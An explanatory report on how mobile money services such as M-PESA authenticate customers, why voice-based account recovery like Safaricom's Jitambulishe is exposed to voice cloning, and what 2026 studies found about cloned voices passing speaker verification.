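# Voice cloning and the security of mobile money and phone-based authentication

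## How does mobile money identify its customers, and where does a voice count?

Mobile money is an account run by a phone operator, alone or with a partner, that people can use without a bank account. The customer's phone number is the account number. Shopkeepers and kiosk owners, known as agents, take in cash and credit it to the account, or pay cash out of it. Customers can also send money to other phones, pay bills and buy goods. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. It matters to mobile money because customers use the same phone for their account and for calls, and because operators, customers and customers' families have long treated a voice on the line as some evidence of who is speaking.

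*The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), written for the GSMA, the operators' trade association, counted 2.3 billion registered accounts at the end of 2025. About a quarter of them, 593 million, had been used in the previous 30 days. Over the year, 347 services in 102 countries handled more than $2.1 trillion, double the value of four years earlier. Sub-Saharan Africa had 341 million of the active accounts and $1.4 trillion of the value; South Asia had 110 million active accounts, and East Asia and the Pacific 100 million. There are fewer customers than accounts because many customers hold several. World Bank survey data in the same report show that almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had no formal account except mobile money in 2024, so a lockout leaves them with no formal account.

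The GSMA counts a service as mobile money only if people without bank accounts can use it and it has a network of agents beyond bank branches and cash machines. Mobile money had 30 million registered agents in 2025, of whom 11 million were active in a given month, and agents took in $430 billion in cash. Phone-based payments are a wider class that includes bank payments made through a phone, such as those on UPI, India's national system for instant transfers between bank accounts.

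M-PESA, which the operator Safaricom has run since 2007, is the dominant mobile money service in Kenya. In the year to March 2026 it had 41.7 million active customers and processed 46.4 billion transactions worth 41.7 trillion shillings (Wakoba, 2026, *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases*). Much of what follows concerns M-PESA because Safaricom built the best-documented system in Africa for verifying customers by voice.

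### What a payment asks for

On a basic phone, customers reach their accounts through USSD, a system of text menus that opens when they dial a short code and needs no internet connection. To send money, they enter the recipient's number and the amount, then confirm with a PIN.

Security engineers sort proofs of identity into three kinds: something a person knows, something a person holds, and something that is part of the person's body. *Security recommendations to protect against Digital Financial Services SIM risks* (2022), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, uses the same division. An ordinary mobile money payment relies on the first two. The customer knows a PIN and holds a SIM card, the chip that links a handset to a phone number, and the network authenticates the SIM whenever the customer opens a USSD menu. M-PESA's smartphone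 app also accepts a fingerprint or a face in place of the typed PIN. None of these checks uses the customer's voice, so a person could use the account for years without speaking to the operator.

Requiring both the SIM and the PIN is a decent arrangement for a system that has to work on the cheapest handsets, because stealing the phone or learning the PIN is not enough on its own. Repeated wrong guesses at the PIN also lock the account.

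Mobile money identification is weak because it depends heavily on the phone number. Operators reassign dormant numbers, and the ITU warns that the new holder of a number may end up with the previous holder's mobile money account if nobody tells the service about the change. An account can change hands this way without any fraud, because it is tied to the number and the number is tied to the SIM. The ITU advises the service to block the account until it has verified the new holder.

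### Who listens to the voice

A voice counts when something has gone wrong or when somebody calls. The listener may be a machine, an employee of the operator, or a customer or relative, and each listens for something different.

Speaker verification software decides whether a caller is who they claim to be by comparing their speech with a voiceprint, a numerical summary of the customer's voice that the operator stored earlier. To deceive it, an impostor has to sound like that customer by the software's measure of similarity, which differs from a human listener's.

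Call-centre staff identify callers mostly by their answers to questions. *Getting started with Safaricom's voice biometrics system, Jitambulishe* (Chenze, 2018), a Kenyan customer's account, describes how staff asked for the caller's full name and details of recent activity on the line, such as the last transaction, before voice software arrived. Chenze found this irritating, and also weak because people close to a customer may know such things. Staff have no recording to compare the caller's voice with, so it plays no formal part in the check, but it probably influences their judgement. A caller whose voice fits the name, age and sex on the record gives them less reason to hesitate. The ITU asks operators to train staff never to depart from the set checks and never to disclose customer information before completing them, which suggests that sympathetic or plausible callers sometimes get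 further than they should.

Customers and their relatives have the least evidence for judging whether a caller is genuine. Some of the frauds that reach them are social engineering, in which the fraudster deceives a person into handing over money, codes or access. The caller needs only to sound official. Biometric Update's *Safaricom considers fingerprint biometrics for SIM registration* describes a 2018 case in Kenya in which callers posing as operator staff talked customers into giving up personal details and PINs, then took over their numbers. Police arrested 22 suspects, some of them Safaricom employees. Anthony, Sambuli and Sharma (2024), in *Security and Trust in Africa’s Digital Financial Inclusion Landscape*, list several similar frauds, including one in which the caller claims to have sent money by mistake and asks for it back. None of these schemes requires a particular person's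 voice, so a clone adds little to them except perhaps a more convincing accent.

Friends and family are different, because they respond to a person they know. The Institute for Security Studies' *Weak enforcement measures exacerbate SIM swapping in the DRC* reported in December 2025 that impostors in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo took over a victim's number and asked friends as far away as Kenya for help with three months' rent. One friend escaped only because their account was empty. The request was persuasive because it came from a familiar number. If the impostors could also imitate the victim's voice, friends would lose the obvious way to check, which is to call back and listen.

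Safaricom named social engineering as the leading fraud threat to its customers in the year to March 2026, but Wakoba reports that the largest contributor was in-person social engineering, which does not need a cloned voice.

### Why account recovery matters most

Account recovery means getting back into an account after losing the PIN, the SIM card or the phone. A customer who has forgotten their M-PESA PIN needs a start key, a four-digit number that activates the service and lets them choose a new PIN. A customer who has lost their phone needs a SIM swap, which moves the phone number to a new SIM card. Both requests are common, and an operator with forty million customers has to grant large numbers of them.

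Each of them also replaces either the SIM or the PIN, the two proofs that protect a payment, and the operator grants it on the basis of some other proof. If that proof is weaker than the SIM and the PIN together, the account is only as safe as the weaker proof, however carefully the customer guards the PIN. A voice can therefore matter a great deal even in a system that never uses one to approve payments.

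A SIM swap is fraudulent when the owner of the number did not ask for it. The ITU describes the fraud as tricking an operator into issuing a replacement for the victim's SIM, and notes that it gives access to accounts that rely on USSD or on one-time codes, which arrive by text message or call and work for a single login or payment. Bank accounts that send such codes to the phone are therefore exposed along with mobile money. Account recovery, which involves both replacing SIMs and issuing start keys, also attracts dishonest insiders. Safaricom classifies SIM swaps as identity theft and the issue of unauthorised start keys as a breach of company policy in its fraud reports, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise* (2025).

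Most of the barriers that operators use do not involve voice. According to Dealfish's *How to Change or Reset M-PESA PIN* (2026), an April guide on a Kenyan classifieds site and so not the strongest source, customers can reset a forgotten PIN through USSD with their national identity number and security questions they set up beforehand. Customers without such questions, and anyone who has replaced a SIM in the past week, must go to a Safaricom shop with their original identity card. The rule on replaced SIMs means that a new SIM does not lead straight to a new PIN. Commsrisk's *Safaricom CEO Promises Biometrics and Mobile Money Suspension* reported that Safaricom had announced a similar measure at the time of the arrests in Kenya, saying it would temporarily suspend access to M-PESA funds whenever the SIM changed.

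Customers could still prove their identity by phone. In 2022 Safaricom offered an optional lock against SIM swaps. With the lock on, it would replace a SIM only at a shop or care desk, for a customer with an identity card, or after a call to customer care, according to TechArena's *How to stop Safaricom SIM Swap and protect yourself* (2022). The same year, the ITU advised operators to carry out a biometric check before any SIM swap but did not specify which kind. An operator that already held millions of voiceprints could reasonably have thought that a voice check met this advice. Congolese rules now require fingerprints and photographs for SIM replacements.

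### Jitambulishe

Safaricom launched Jitambulishe (Swahili for "identify yourself"), a speaker verification system for its customer-care lines, on 11 December 2017. GSMA's *Mobile based voice biometric identity*, one of the earliest descriptions of the system, is by a GSMA staff member who enrolled to try it.

Customers enrol in one call. They give a national identity number, repeat a set sentence three times in English or Swahili, and enter their M-PESA PIN, which Chenze was asked for through a prompt on the handset. Enrolment therefore required the SIM, the PIN and the identity number together, a stricter check than any the customer would face afterwards. Safaricom presented the voice check as a replacement for security questions, saying that enrolled customers could show ownership of the line by speaking a phrase, with no further vetting.

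Every customer who enrols in Jitambulishe in the same language says the same sentence, which declares that the caller's voice is a password. Safaricom prints the sentence on its website, whereas a PIN or the answer to a security question is meant to be secret and differs from one customer to the next. Knowing the words therefore doesn't help identify the caller, and the check depends entirely on the sound of the voice.

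If the system accepts the voice, it continues to the service the caller asked for. If not, it apologises and transfers the call to call-centre staff. Some such fallback is unavoidable, because speaker verification sometimes rejects the right person, and a customer with a bad line or a sore throat still needs the account. But it means that staff decide what happens after a failed match, so the caller is not automatically refused. Voice enrolment added a quick route into customer care but left the older route through staff open.

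What a voice can open depends on how thoroughly Safaricom has vetted the customer. Safaricom's *Jitambulishe*, the company's help page as it stood in May 2025, sets out two levels:

| Level | How the customer reaches it | What the voice then opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Enrols by phone | Unlocking the M-PESA account; hearing the M-PESA balance; the PUK, a code that unblocks a SIM card; barring and unbarring the line; the PIN and points of Bonga, the loyalty scheme |
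| 2 | Enrols by phone, then passes further vetting by Safaricom | Replacing the SIM; the M-PESA PIN or start key |

Neither level allows a voice to send money, but the difference between them is large. An impostor who passed at level 1 could learn a balance or lift a block, which is an intrusion and might help with a later deception, but would still have neither the PIN nor the SIM. At level 2, the voice check guards access to both. The help page does not say what the further vetting consists of, which matters a good deal because vetting shows that the right person enrolled but cannot show who is speaking a year later.

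The GSMA's description from the launch has no second level. The caller says the phrase, the system verifies it, and the caller gets a new start key. Either Safaricom tightened the service between 2017 and 2025, or the description left out a step. If Safaricom did tighten it, it did so in the right place.

It is harder to establish whether Jitambulishe still works in this form at the end of 2026. Safaricom's enrolment instructions were online in mid-2025, and that September its *Data Privacy Statement* still provided for collecting voice biometrics from callers to its automated lines. In April 2026, *Safaricom's Zuri on trial* (Muthoni, 2026) reported that callers to the main lines now typically reach Zuri, an AI assistant, and that Safaricom uses voice authentication among its ways of identifying customers. The Dealfish guide, from the same month, does not list voice among the ways to recover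 a PIN. Safaricom does not appear to have announced an end to the service. Most likely it continues in some form while Safaricom steers customers towards USSD and the app for the most important requests, but nobody outside the company can say with confidence what customers can still do by voice authentication.

Zuri also matters for the fallback, in which staff help genuine customers whose voices fail to match. Muthoni's article covers a High Court petition by Victor Odhiambo, who alleges that customers reporting fraud or mistaken transfers cannot reliably reach a person. The court has yet to test this claim. If he is right, these genuine customers may wait a long time for help, and fraud victims may not reach anyone in time to stop a transfer.

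### What people believed about voices in 2017 and 2018

Safaricom introduced Jitambulishe to combat fraud. In its launch announcement, carried by Kenyan Collective, the company promised that encryption would prevent anyone from reverse-engineering the system to pose as another person. It also said that it did not store voice recordings, only a voiceprint made up of a string of numbers and characters. In Equity Axis' *Safaricom sets pace in telecom sector with Jitambulishe voice biometrics system* (2018), the linguistics instructor Luka Wandanje went further. He argued that a mimic may imitate a voice but cannot alter the vocal tract, and that because the software measures permanent features of the body, "it cannot be fooled into thinking it is another person".

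Wandanje's argument is weak where it moves from the body to the sound, because speaker verification infers the speaker from a phone signal without examining the vocal tract. The argument had some force against human mimics, who struggle to produce that signal with a different vocal tract. Cloning software generates the signal directly, and researchers have since got cloned voices past speaker verification in published tests.

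Safaricom's assurance was narrower and may well have been accurate. Encrypting voiceprints protects against someone who steals the company's records, but not against someone who already has a recording of the customer from elsewhere, and a voice is hard to keep private. Chenze, writing in August 2018, was more careful than either. He called Jitambulishe a noble feature and reminded readers to keep guarding their personal details, since someone who took over their SIM could do disastrous harm.

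The operator doesn't deserve much blame for this. In 2017 the practical alternative was a set of questions that a spouse or colleague could often answer, so voice recognition was plausibly an improvement. The claim has aged badly because it treated a limit on what impostors could do then as a permanent property of voices.

### Other services that accept a voice

Vodacom Tanzania followed with SautiPass in May 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Vodacom Tanzania introduces voice biometrics for access to services*. The list of services is nearly the same as Safaricom's. ITWeb Africa's *Vodacom Tanzania links voice recognition with M-Pesa* lists access to the PUK, the unlocking of an M-Pesa account, the M-Pesa PIN or start key, and SIM replacement, so the system covers recovery of both the PIN and the SIM. The company's customer service director, Harriet Lwakatare, called it part of a two-step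 process, so customers should need something besides their voice. The protection this adds depends on the other step. If it is possession of the customer's SIM, it protects a PIN reset well, but it cannot easily protect the replacement of a SIM that the customer says is lost.

Vodacom also said that customers would no longer have to answer verification questions or carry an identity card to a shop. This was the appeal, and it meant that the voice replaced both checks.

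TechCabal's *Fraudsters don’t think AI can do the job yet*, from about 2023, reports that the mobile app of Stanbic IBTC, a Nigerian bank, lets customers buy airtime and transfer money to saved beneficiaries by voice command, and that Standard Bank in South Africa lets customers make payments and interbank transactions by voice. TechCabal treats both as openings for voice cloning. That may overstate the risk, because a bank can accept a spoken command without using the voice to identify the customer. If the customer has already opened the app with a PIN or a fingerprint, a cloned voice doesn't help an impostor who lacks the unlocked phone. The risk is greater if the bank relies on the sound of the voice to identify the customer. In either case, Stanbic IBTC's restriction to saved beneficiaries limits the damage, since transfers can go only to people the customer has already chosen.

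According to the same article, financial firms across sub-Saharan Africa also use voice and face recognition to sign up people who lack the identity documents that anti-money-laundering rules normally require. It lists Econet Wireless, a Zimbabwean operator, among the recent adopters of this sort of technology. Esigie Aguele of VerifyMe Nigeria, an identity company, warned that criminals could use deepfake tools to open accounts under false identities. A new customer has no earlier voiceprint, so the firm has to check that the applicant is a real person instead of matching the voice to a known customer.

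Among the services described here, the operators' systems let a voice recover all or part of an account, and only the two banks let a spoken instruction move money. Account recovery is the more serious risk for mobile money, because whoever recovers an account can then make payments as usual, with a valid SIM and PIN.

### Why operators chose voice

Money was a large part of the reason for verifying callers by voice. Safaricom's call centres were receiving over 300,000 calls a day when Jitambulishe launched, and in the announcement that Kenyan Collective published, Joseph Ogutu, the director of strategy, complained about how much of each call was spent verifying the customer. The GSMA argued that callers who arrive already verified take up less staff time, and those the automated system can serve take up none. It also suggested that operators could charge aid programmes that send benefits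 to phones for confirming by voice that the intended person was on the line.

Handsets were another reason to use voice. In the *Jitambulishe* passage of its 2018 annual report, Safaricom reported that customers used its USSD menus 24 million times a day, while a little over 700,000 people opened its smartphone app. A customer cannot scan a fingerprint or a face on a basic phone, but every phone has a microphone. The gap has narrowed since, though not everywhere. Anthony and colleagues reported that 25 per cent of Africa's population used mobile internet in 2023, while 43 per cent had a mobile subscription. They also noted that people with limited literacy find digital financial services hard to navigate. Spoken prompts and answers require no reading. Vodacom Tanzania made a related point about people who cannot easily travel to a shop.

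The strongest case for voice came from blind customers, but accounts of it often confuse two separate products. Early in December 2017, a few days before Jitambulishe, Safaricom opened a phone line on which visually impaired customers could check their M-PESA balance. As Safaricom described it, the customer enters the PIN on the keypad and hears the balance read out. The customer hears a machine's voice but still proves their identity with the PIN. Yet the Jitambulishe launch announcement said that these customers identified themselves by their voices, and the GSMA gave a similar account. Both products ran on the same voice platform, which may explain the confusion, and by 2025 an enrolled customer could get a balance by voice at level 1.

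An operator could immediately stop accepting voices as proof of identity and still keep a line that reads out balances to customers who enter a PIN. Replacing spoken help for customers who cannot see a menu or do not know when to type would be harder.

Before the balance line was introduced, visually impaired customers relied on other people to make their transactions and sometimes had to tell them their PINs. Jonah Simba, who ran IT programmes for the Kenya Union of the Blind, told Kenyan Collective's *M-PESA For The Blind* that when he withdrew or sent money on a basic phone, he had to trust both the agent and his own helper not to mislead him. Business Daily's *Voice tech to ease M-Pesa transactions for the blind* put the number of visually impaired Kenyans at about 1.3 million and reported Ogutu's view that keeping the PIN secret was their main difficulty. For a customer whose helper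 already knows the PIN, the risk of voice cloning should be weighed against the risk of the helper misusing it.

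## How does a machine recognise a speaker, and why can a copied voice pass?

Speaker verification software compares a caller's voice with the voice on file for the customer and produces a single score for how alike they are. Voice checks are weak against cloning largely because of how the software calculates that score.

### From a voice to a score

Before any customer calls, developers train a neural network on recordings of many people. They adjust it until it produces similar outputs for recordings of the same person and dissimilar outputs for recordings of different people. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained the network in *ReDimNet2+* on about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 speakers.

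The output is an embedding, a list of numbers (often 192) that represents the voice. No single number corresponds to pitch, accent or anything else a listener could name, and the list is useful only for comparison with other lists. A good embedding captures the speaker's characteristics and leaves out the effects of the microphone, the room, background noise and compression on the line.

At enrolment the customer speaks, usually more than once, and the operator stores the resulting embedding as the voiceprint. *Text-Dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2026) describes a competition entry whose developers cut the silences out of three recordings, joined the recordings and made one embedding. Safaricom's Jitambulishe also asks for three repetitions.

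When somebody later calls and claims to be that customer, the software makes a fresh embedding from the caller's speech and compares it with the voiceprint. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, and ‖a‖ is the length of list a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For two very short lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Doubling every number in one list would not change the score, because it depends on the pattern of the numbers, not their overall size. The highest possible score is 1. The system accepts the caller if the score reaches the operator's chosen threshold.

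### Fixed phrases and free speech

Some systems require the caller to say a set phrase (text-dependent verification), and others work on whatever the caller says (text-independent verification). Jitambulishe uses a set phrase.

A fixed phrase makes the comparison easier because both recordings contain the same sounds in the same order, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the speaker. This matters on a customer-care line, where callers don't want to talk to a machine for half a minute. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) notes that short recordings often give unreliable embeddings and more errors. The system can also check the words. The competition entry multiplied its speaker score by the estimated probability that the caller had said the right phrase, so the right person saying the wrong phrase would score badly.

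Free-speech systems can verify callers in the background while they talk to call-centre staff. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that many deployments use background verification for routine business and a prompted phrase for high-value transactions.

The same survey points out that a fixed phrase is vulnerable to anyone who has a recording of the customer saying it, and that changing the prompt from call to call reduces this risk. A changing prompt works well against recordings, since nobody can have recorded words the customer has not yet said, but much less well against cloning, which can produce new words.

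### Two errors and one threshold

A verification system's false acceptance rate is the share of impostors it lets in, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine customers it turns away. Both rates depend on the same threshold.

Suppose a customer calls ten times and the software scores the calls at 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.47. The low scores might be a bad line and a heavy cold. Ten other people then call, each claiming to be the customer, and score 0.58, 0.51, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.05. All these scores are invented, and they give the following results:

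| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 30% (3 of 10 impostors) | 0% |
| 0.53 | 10% (1 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10 genuine calls) |
| 0.60 | 0% | 20% (2 of 10) |
| 0.70 | 0% | 50% (5 of 10) |

With a higher threshold, the system rejects more impostors but also more of the customer's own calls. At 0.53, it wrongly accepts 10 per cent of impostor calls and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the customer's. This shared rate is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because they can sum up a system in one figure without choosing a threshold.

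The equal error rate, measured at the setting where a system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers, is a poor guide for an operator guarding money, who would use a much stricter setting. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) tested two freely available voice systems on recordings of 40 speakers and found equal error rates of 0.9 and 8.4 per cent. With the threshold set to let through only one impostor in a thousand, the better system still accepted 94.9 per cent of genuine comparisons, but the weaker one accepted only 45.3 per cent.

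Even the better figure would mean many failed matches at an operator's scale. Safaricom took about 300,000 calls a day in 2017. If all of them had come from genuine customers and gone through a system that rejected 5.1 per cent of them, about 15,000 callers a day would have ended up with staff after a failed match. This is only a rough illustration, because the recordings in the test were not Kenyan phone calls, but it shows why operators cannot simply raise the threshold.

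The best current systems do better, and they work well against ordinary impostors. Borodin and colleagues reached an equal error rate of 0.35 per cent on a standard test with four-second clips, and 1.99 per cent when they pooled 26 artificially degraded versions of the recordings, some of which imitated telephone compression. They left tests on real telephone speech for later. The earlier version of the network they started from had a published rate of 0.29 per cent on whole recordings but 1.6 per cent on four-second clips. This fits the general experience that short speech is harder to recognise, although they did not isolate the cause.

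### Why a copy can pass

All of these error rates come from natural speech. Researchers measure false acceptances by comparing recordings of different people and counting how often the software mistakes one for another. Ahmed and Imtiaz scored a million such pairs, in which the speakers used their own voices and were not trying to sound like anyone else. The resulting rate does not show how often the software would accept a copied voice.

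In the invented example, a threshold of 0.60 kept out all ten impostors. Suppose an eleventh caller uses a clone of the customer's voice and scores 0.68 (also invented). The system would accept the clone, but the false acceptance rate would still be zero because it is measured on natural impostors. A threshold of 0.70 would stop the clone but also reject half of the customer's own calls.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set a strict threshold that should admit one natural impostor in 10,000, but a large share of cloned samples passed. They give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical score range for two genuine recordings of one person. Clones from their three cloning systems averaged between 0.56 and 0.68.

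In that study the clones still scored somewhat below real speech, so a carefully chosen threshold might keep most of them out, but newer results make this less promising. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) scored clones from their own system across 55 sets of recordings in many languages. The clones averaged 0.81 similarity to the person's reference recording, while a second genuine recording of the same person averaged 0.74. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in English, with 0.73 for clones and 0.69 for real speech. This happens because people vary from one recording to the next, while a clone stays close to the sample it was made from.

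These comparisons probably overstate the clones' performance. Zhu and colleagues compared each clone with the clip it copied, whereas an operator's voiceprint comes from a separate enrolment call. Clark and colleagues scored their clones with the same software they had used to refine their system, and the clones outscored genuine speech only on clean recordings of people reading aloud. On recordings from everyday settings, which are closer to a phone call, genuine speech scored slightly higher, at 0.79 against 0.77. But that gap is far too narrow for a threshold to separate the two, so any setting that excludes most of the clones also excludes most of the customers.

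A high score does not mean the clone would fool everybody. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (Zhong, Ross and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people told real recordings of their own voice from clones with 87 per cent accuracy, mainly by accent and the rhythm and melody of the speech. In the paper's own test, 47 listeners judged 200 pairs of recordings, and the scores from two speaker verification models were almost unrelated to how alike the listeners thought the speakers sounded. Developers of cloning systems use the same kind of score to judge their progress.

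Speaker verification software measures how closely a voice resembles the customer's, and a good clone resembles it closely. The software is working as designed when it accepts one, because developers did not build it to detect whether a human is speaking. Training may even make clones harder for it to detect. Developers train it to disregard the effects of microphones, noise and compression, and it may well learn to disregard faint traces of machine generation too.

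A clone detector checks whether speech is human, rather than whose voice it is. How well it can do this over a phone line is a separate problem. Even a reliable detector could not replace speaker verification, because an impostor speaking naturally is also human, so a system that relies on voices needs both.

### What a copy costs

Voice cloning software has already learned from a large body of speech how voices differ, so it needs only a sample of a person's voice to copy it. Some systems read text aloud in the copied voice, and others convert one person's speech into another person's voice.

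Early in 2026, Hong and colleagues compared six widely used voice-cloning systems, some commercial and some free. The systems needed between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of the target's speech. The commercial ones cost from about $0.73 to $645 per voice, and the free ones took between ten minutes and two hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

Systems published later in the year need much less. Zhu and colleagues' system works from a few seconds of speech. Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested their Bangla system with samples of five and ten seconds. Clark and colleagues' system runs in real time on a laptop or a smartphone. All three teams released their systems openly, so cloning one more voice costs almost nothing. Across the 2026 research, cloning a voice took between a few seconds and half an hour of audio, and cost between nothing and several hundred dollars.

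For mobile money, the bottom of the range matters more than the top. Someone with a small balance was never worth $645 of effort to attack. A few years ago this protected them by accident, but that protection has mostly gone. A fraudster still has to spend time on each victim and still needs a recording of that person, but a few seconds of speech is enough, and most people say more than that in any phone call.

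### Which languages the systems cover

Voice cloning now works in many languages besides English, so it also concerns operators in countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh. Zhu and colleagues' system covers 646 languages. They trained it on 581,000 hours of recordings, including about 206,000 hours of English and fewer than 18 of Hausa, and it still copes with Hausa.

For 102 of the languages, they ran both real recordings and speech they had generated through transcription software and measured the share of characters it got wrong. A low share means the speech is intelligible.

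| Language | Errors, cloned speech | Errors, real recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Lingala | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Shona | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Zulu | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Hausa | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Chichewa | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Somali | 4.9% | 10.1% |
| Ganda | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| Wolof | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Amharic | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| Igbo | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Yoruba | 21.4% | 18.0% |
| Hindi | 2.6% | 2.5% |
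| Bengali | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Nepali | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Tamil | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Urdu | 28.7% | 80.3% |

The list also includes Xhosa, Oromo, Luo, Fulah, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi and Telugu. Clones often score better than real recordings here, probably because generated speech is clean and regular, which makes it easier for software to transcribe. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the generated speech is better. The Yoruba and Urdu rows mostly reflect weaknesses in the transcription software, which also performs poorly on real speakers of those languages.

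The table does not measure how much a clone sounds like the person copied, which matters to an impostor as much as intelligible Swahili. Evidence on likeness in these languages is much thinner, though the Bangla study has some. Software scored its clones 0.58 to 0.63 for similarity, well below the 0.85 of real recordings but far above the 0.37 of an earlier open system for Indian languages. Native listeners gave the clones 4.51 out of 5 for likeness, close to the 4.79 for real speech. That rating is weak evidence, because the commercial Bangla services in the comparison offered no cloning and listeners still gave one of them 4.17.

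For most African languages, nobody seems to have published even that much. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) includes native speakers' ratings of machine speech in ten of them, but the speech was not cloned and only five listeners rated each language. Swahili scored 4.12 out of 5, Somali 3.76, Wolof 3.65 and Maasai 3.41. India has far better data on machine speech. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) drew on 1,915 raters across ten languages, but it did not study cloning either.

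Cloning software that covers a language may still reproduce some of its accents poorly. When Zhong and colleagues asked listeners to compare clones with real speakers from the listeners' own region, the clones of two Scottish speakers did noticeably worse than those of two Australians. If a similar gap exists between Nairobi Swahili and the Swahili of eastern Congo, for example, a clone may be less convincing to a victim's relatives than to strangers. An operator should not expect the same gap to protect its voice check, because the software's scores bore little relation to those listeners' judgments.

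## How often have cloned voices passed speaker verification in published tests?

In laboratory tests published in 2026, speaker verification systems accepted between about 40 and 90 per cent of cloned voices at settings meant to reject at least 95 per cent of ordinary impostors. These tests used research software and clean recordings. Journalists ran the tests on real accounts over real phone lines, each using a single voice. Nobody seems to have published a test of a mobile money operator's service.

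### The experiment by Hong and colleagues

Hong and colleagues, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, published the test with the strictest setting in January 2026. They picked 50 Mandarin speakers at random from a public collection, 25 men and 25 women, and trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of each person's speech. Two of the systems read text aloud, and the third converts another person's speech into the cloned voice. Each system produced 20 minutes of cloned speech per person, 3,000 minutes in all.

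The researchers set their speaker verification model's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01 per cent, which they describe as standard practice where compliance rules are strict. They then measured the bypass rate, the share of cloned samples that the model accepted as the real person.

| Who is speaking | Share accepted | Out of 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other people, in their own voices | 0.01% | 1 |
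| Clones from the first text-reading system | 56.2% | 5,620 |
| Clones from the second text-reading system | 82.7% | 8,270 |
| Clones from the voice-conversion system | 43.1% | 4,310 |

A setting that should admit one ordinary impostor in 10,000 therefore admitted roughly half or more of the clones. No plausible correction to the figures would eliminate a difference that large, and this is the most reliable part of the result.

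The exact percentages deserve less confidence. When about half of a system's clones pass, the threshold falls in the middle of their scores, so a modest change in the threshold or the sound quality would change the bypass rate substantially. One in 10,000 is the rate the researchers tuned the model to, and they do not report measuring it separately for the Mandarin speakers. They also do not report how many genuine attempts the same threshold would reject, so it is hard to tell whether it would be practical for a phone company.

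Hong and colleagues give no results by speaker, which matters to individual customers. Their bypass rate of 56.2 per cent could mean that everybody's clone passes a little over half the time, or that some people's clones nearly always pass and other people's nearly never do. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of research on identifying people by voice, concludes that how well synthetic speech conveys a person's identity varies with the speaker and the language, which makes the second possibility at least credible.

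Hong and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract that cloning models trained on very small samples can easily get past commercial speaker verification, but they did not test a commercial product. They trained a published research design on VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrity interviews, and tested it on Mandarin read aloud. Some of them work at a bank, and commercial products may well resemble their model, but the paper offers no evidence on that. They also used 20 minutes of speech for every clone, which is not a very small sample, although they list one of their cloning systems as needing as little as half a minute.

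Later accounts can make the claim sound broader again. The survey by Kamel and colleagues lists the test's target as "High-security ASV systems" (ASV is automatic speaker verification). That fits the strict threshold, but a reader could easily take it to mean a bank's own system. The survey does add that the clones were fed to the software as digital files, with little testing of noise or other distortion. Hong and colleagues tested no telephone audio and no African language, so their rates don't directly apply to a call in Swahili on a basic phone.

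### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Two later studies, with different languages and different software, suggest that the result was not specific to one model. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (July 2026) used recordings of 103 English speakers and a verification model with an equal error rate of 1.0 per cent. The model accepted 51.7 per cent of the copied voices at the setting that accepts 1 per cent of ordinary impostors, and 89.1 per cent at a looser setting that accepts 5 per cent of ordinary impostors.

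As a control, the study also tested the same speech generator's stock voices, which do not imitate anyone in particular. The verification model accepted only 1.4 per cent of these at the first setting and 2.7 per cent at the second. Machine speech alone rarely passed, so the copies were accepted because they resembled the person.

In this test, loosening the threshold raised the share of cloned voices accepted from 51.7 to 89.1 per cent, while letting in four more ordinary impostors in every hundred. An operator that loosens its threshold because of bad phone lines could therefore accept many more clones.

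In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) reported results from software that a practising Czech forensic examiner uses to compare voices in criminal cases. The software gives a likelihood ratio, which is above 1 when the evidence favours the two recordings coming from the same person and below 1 when it favours different people. Four genuine recordings of Czech public figures scored between 3.1 and 388. Clones of the same four people from an open 2022 system all scored below 1. Three of four clones from a commercial 2024 service scored above 1 (32.7, 14.9 and 4.6), and the fourth scored 0.002.

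Four voices are far too few to estimate a pass rate, and the recordings were of much better quality than a phone call. Comparing the two generations of clones is still informative, because both were made from about three minutes of each person's speech and were tested against the same software. A voice check that stopped the 2022 clones could have failed against the 2024 ones even if its code had not changed. One of the clones that passed had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the genuine reference, but the software's ratio did not reflect this difference.

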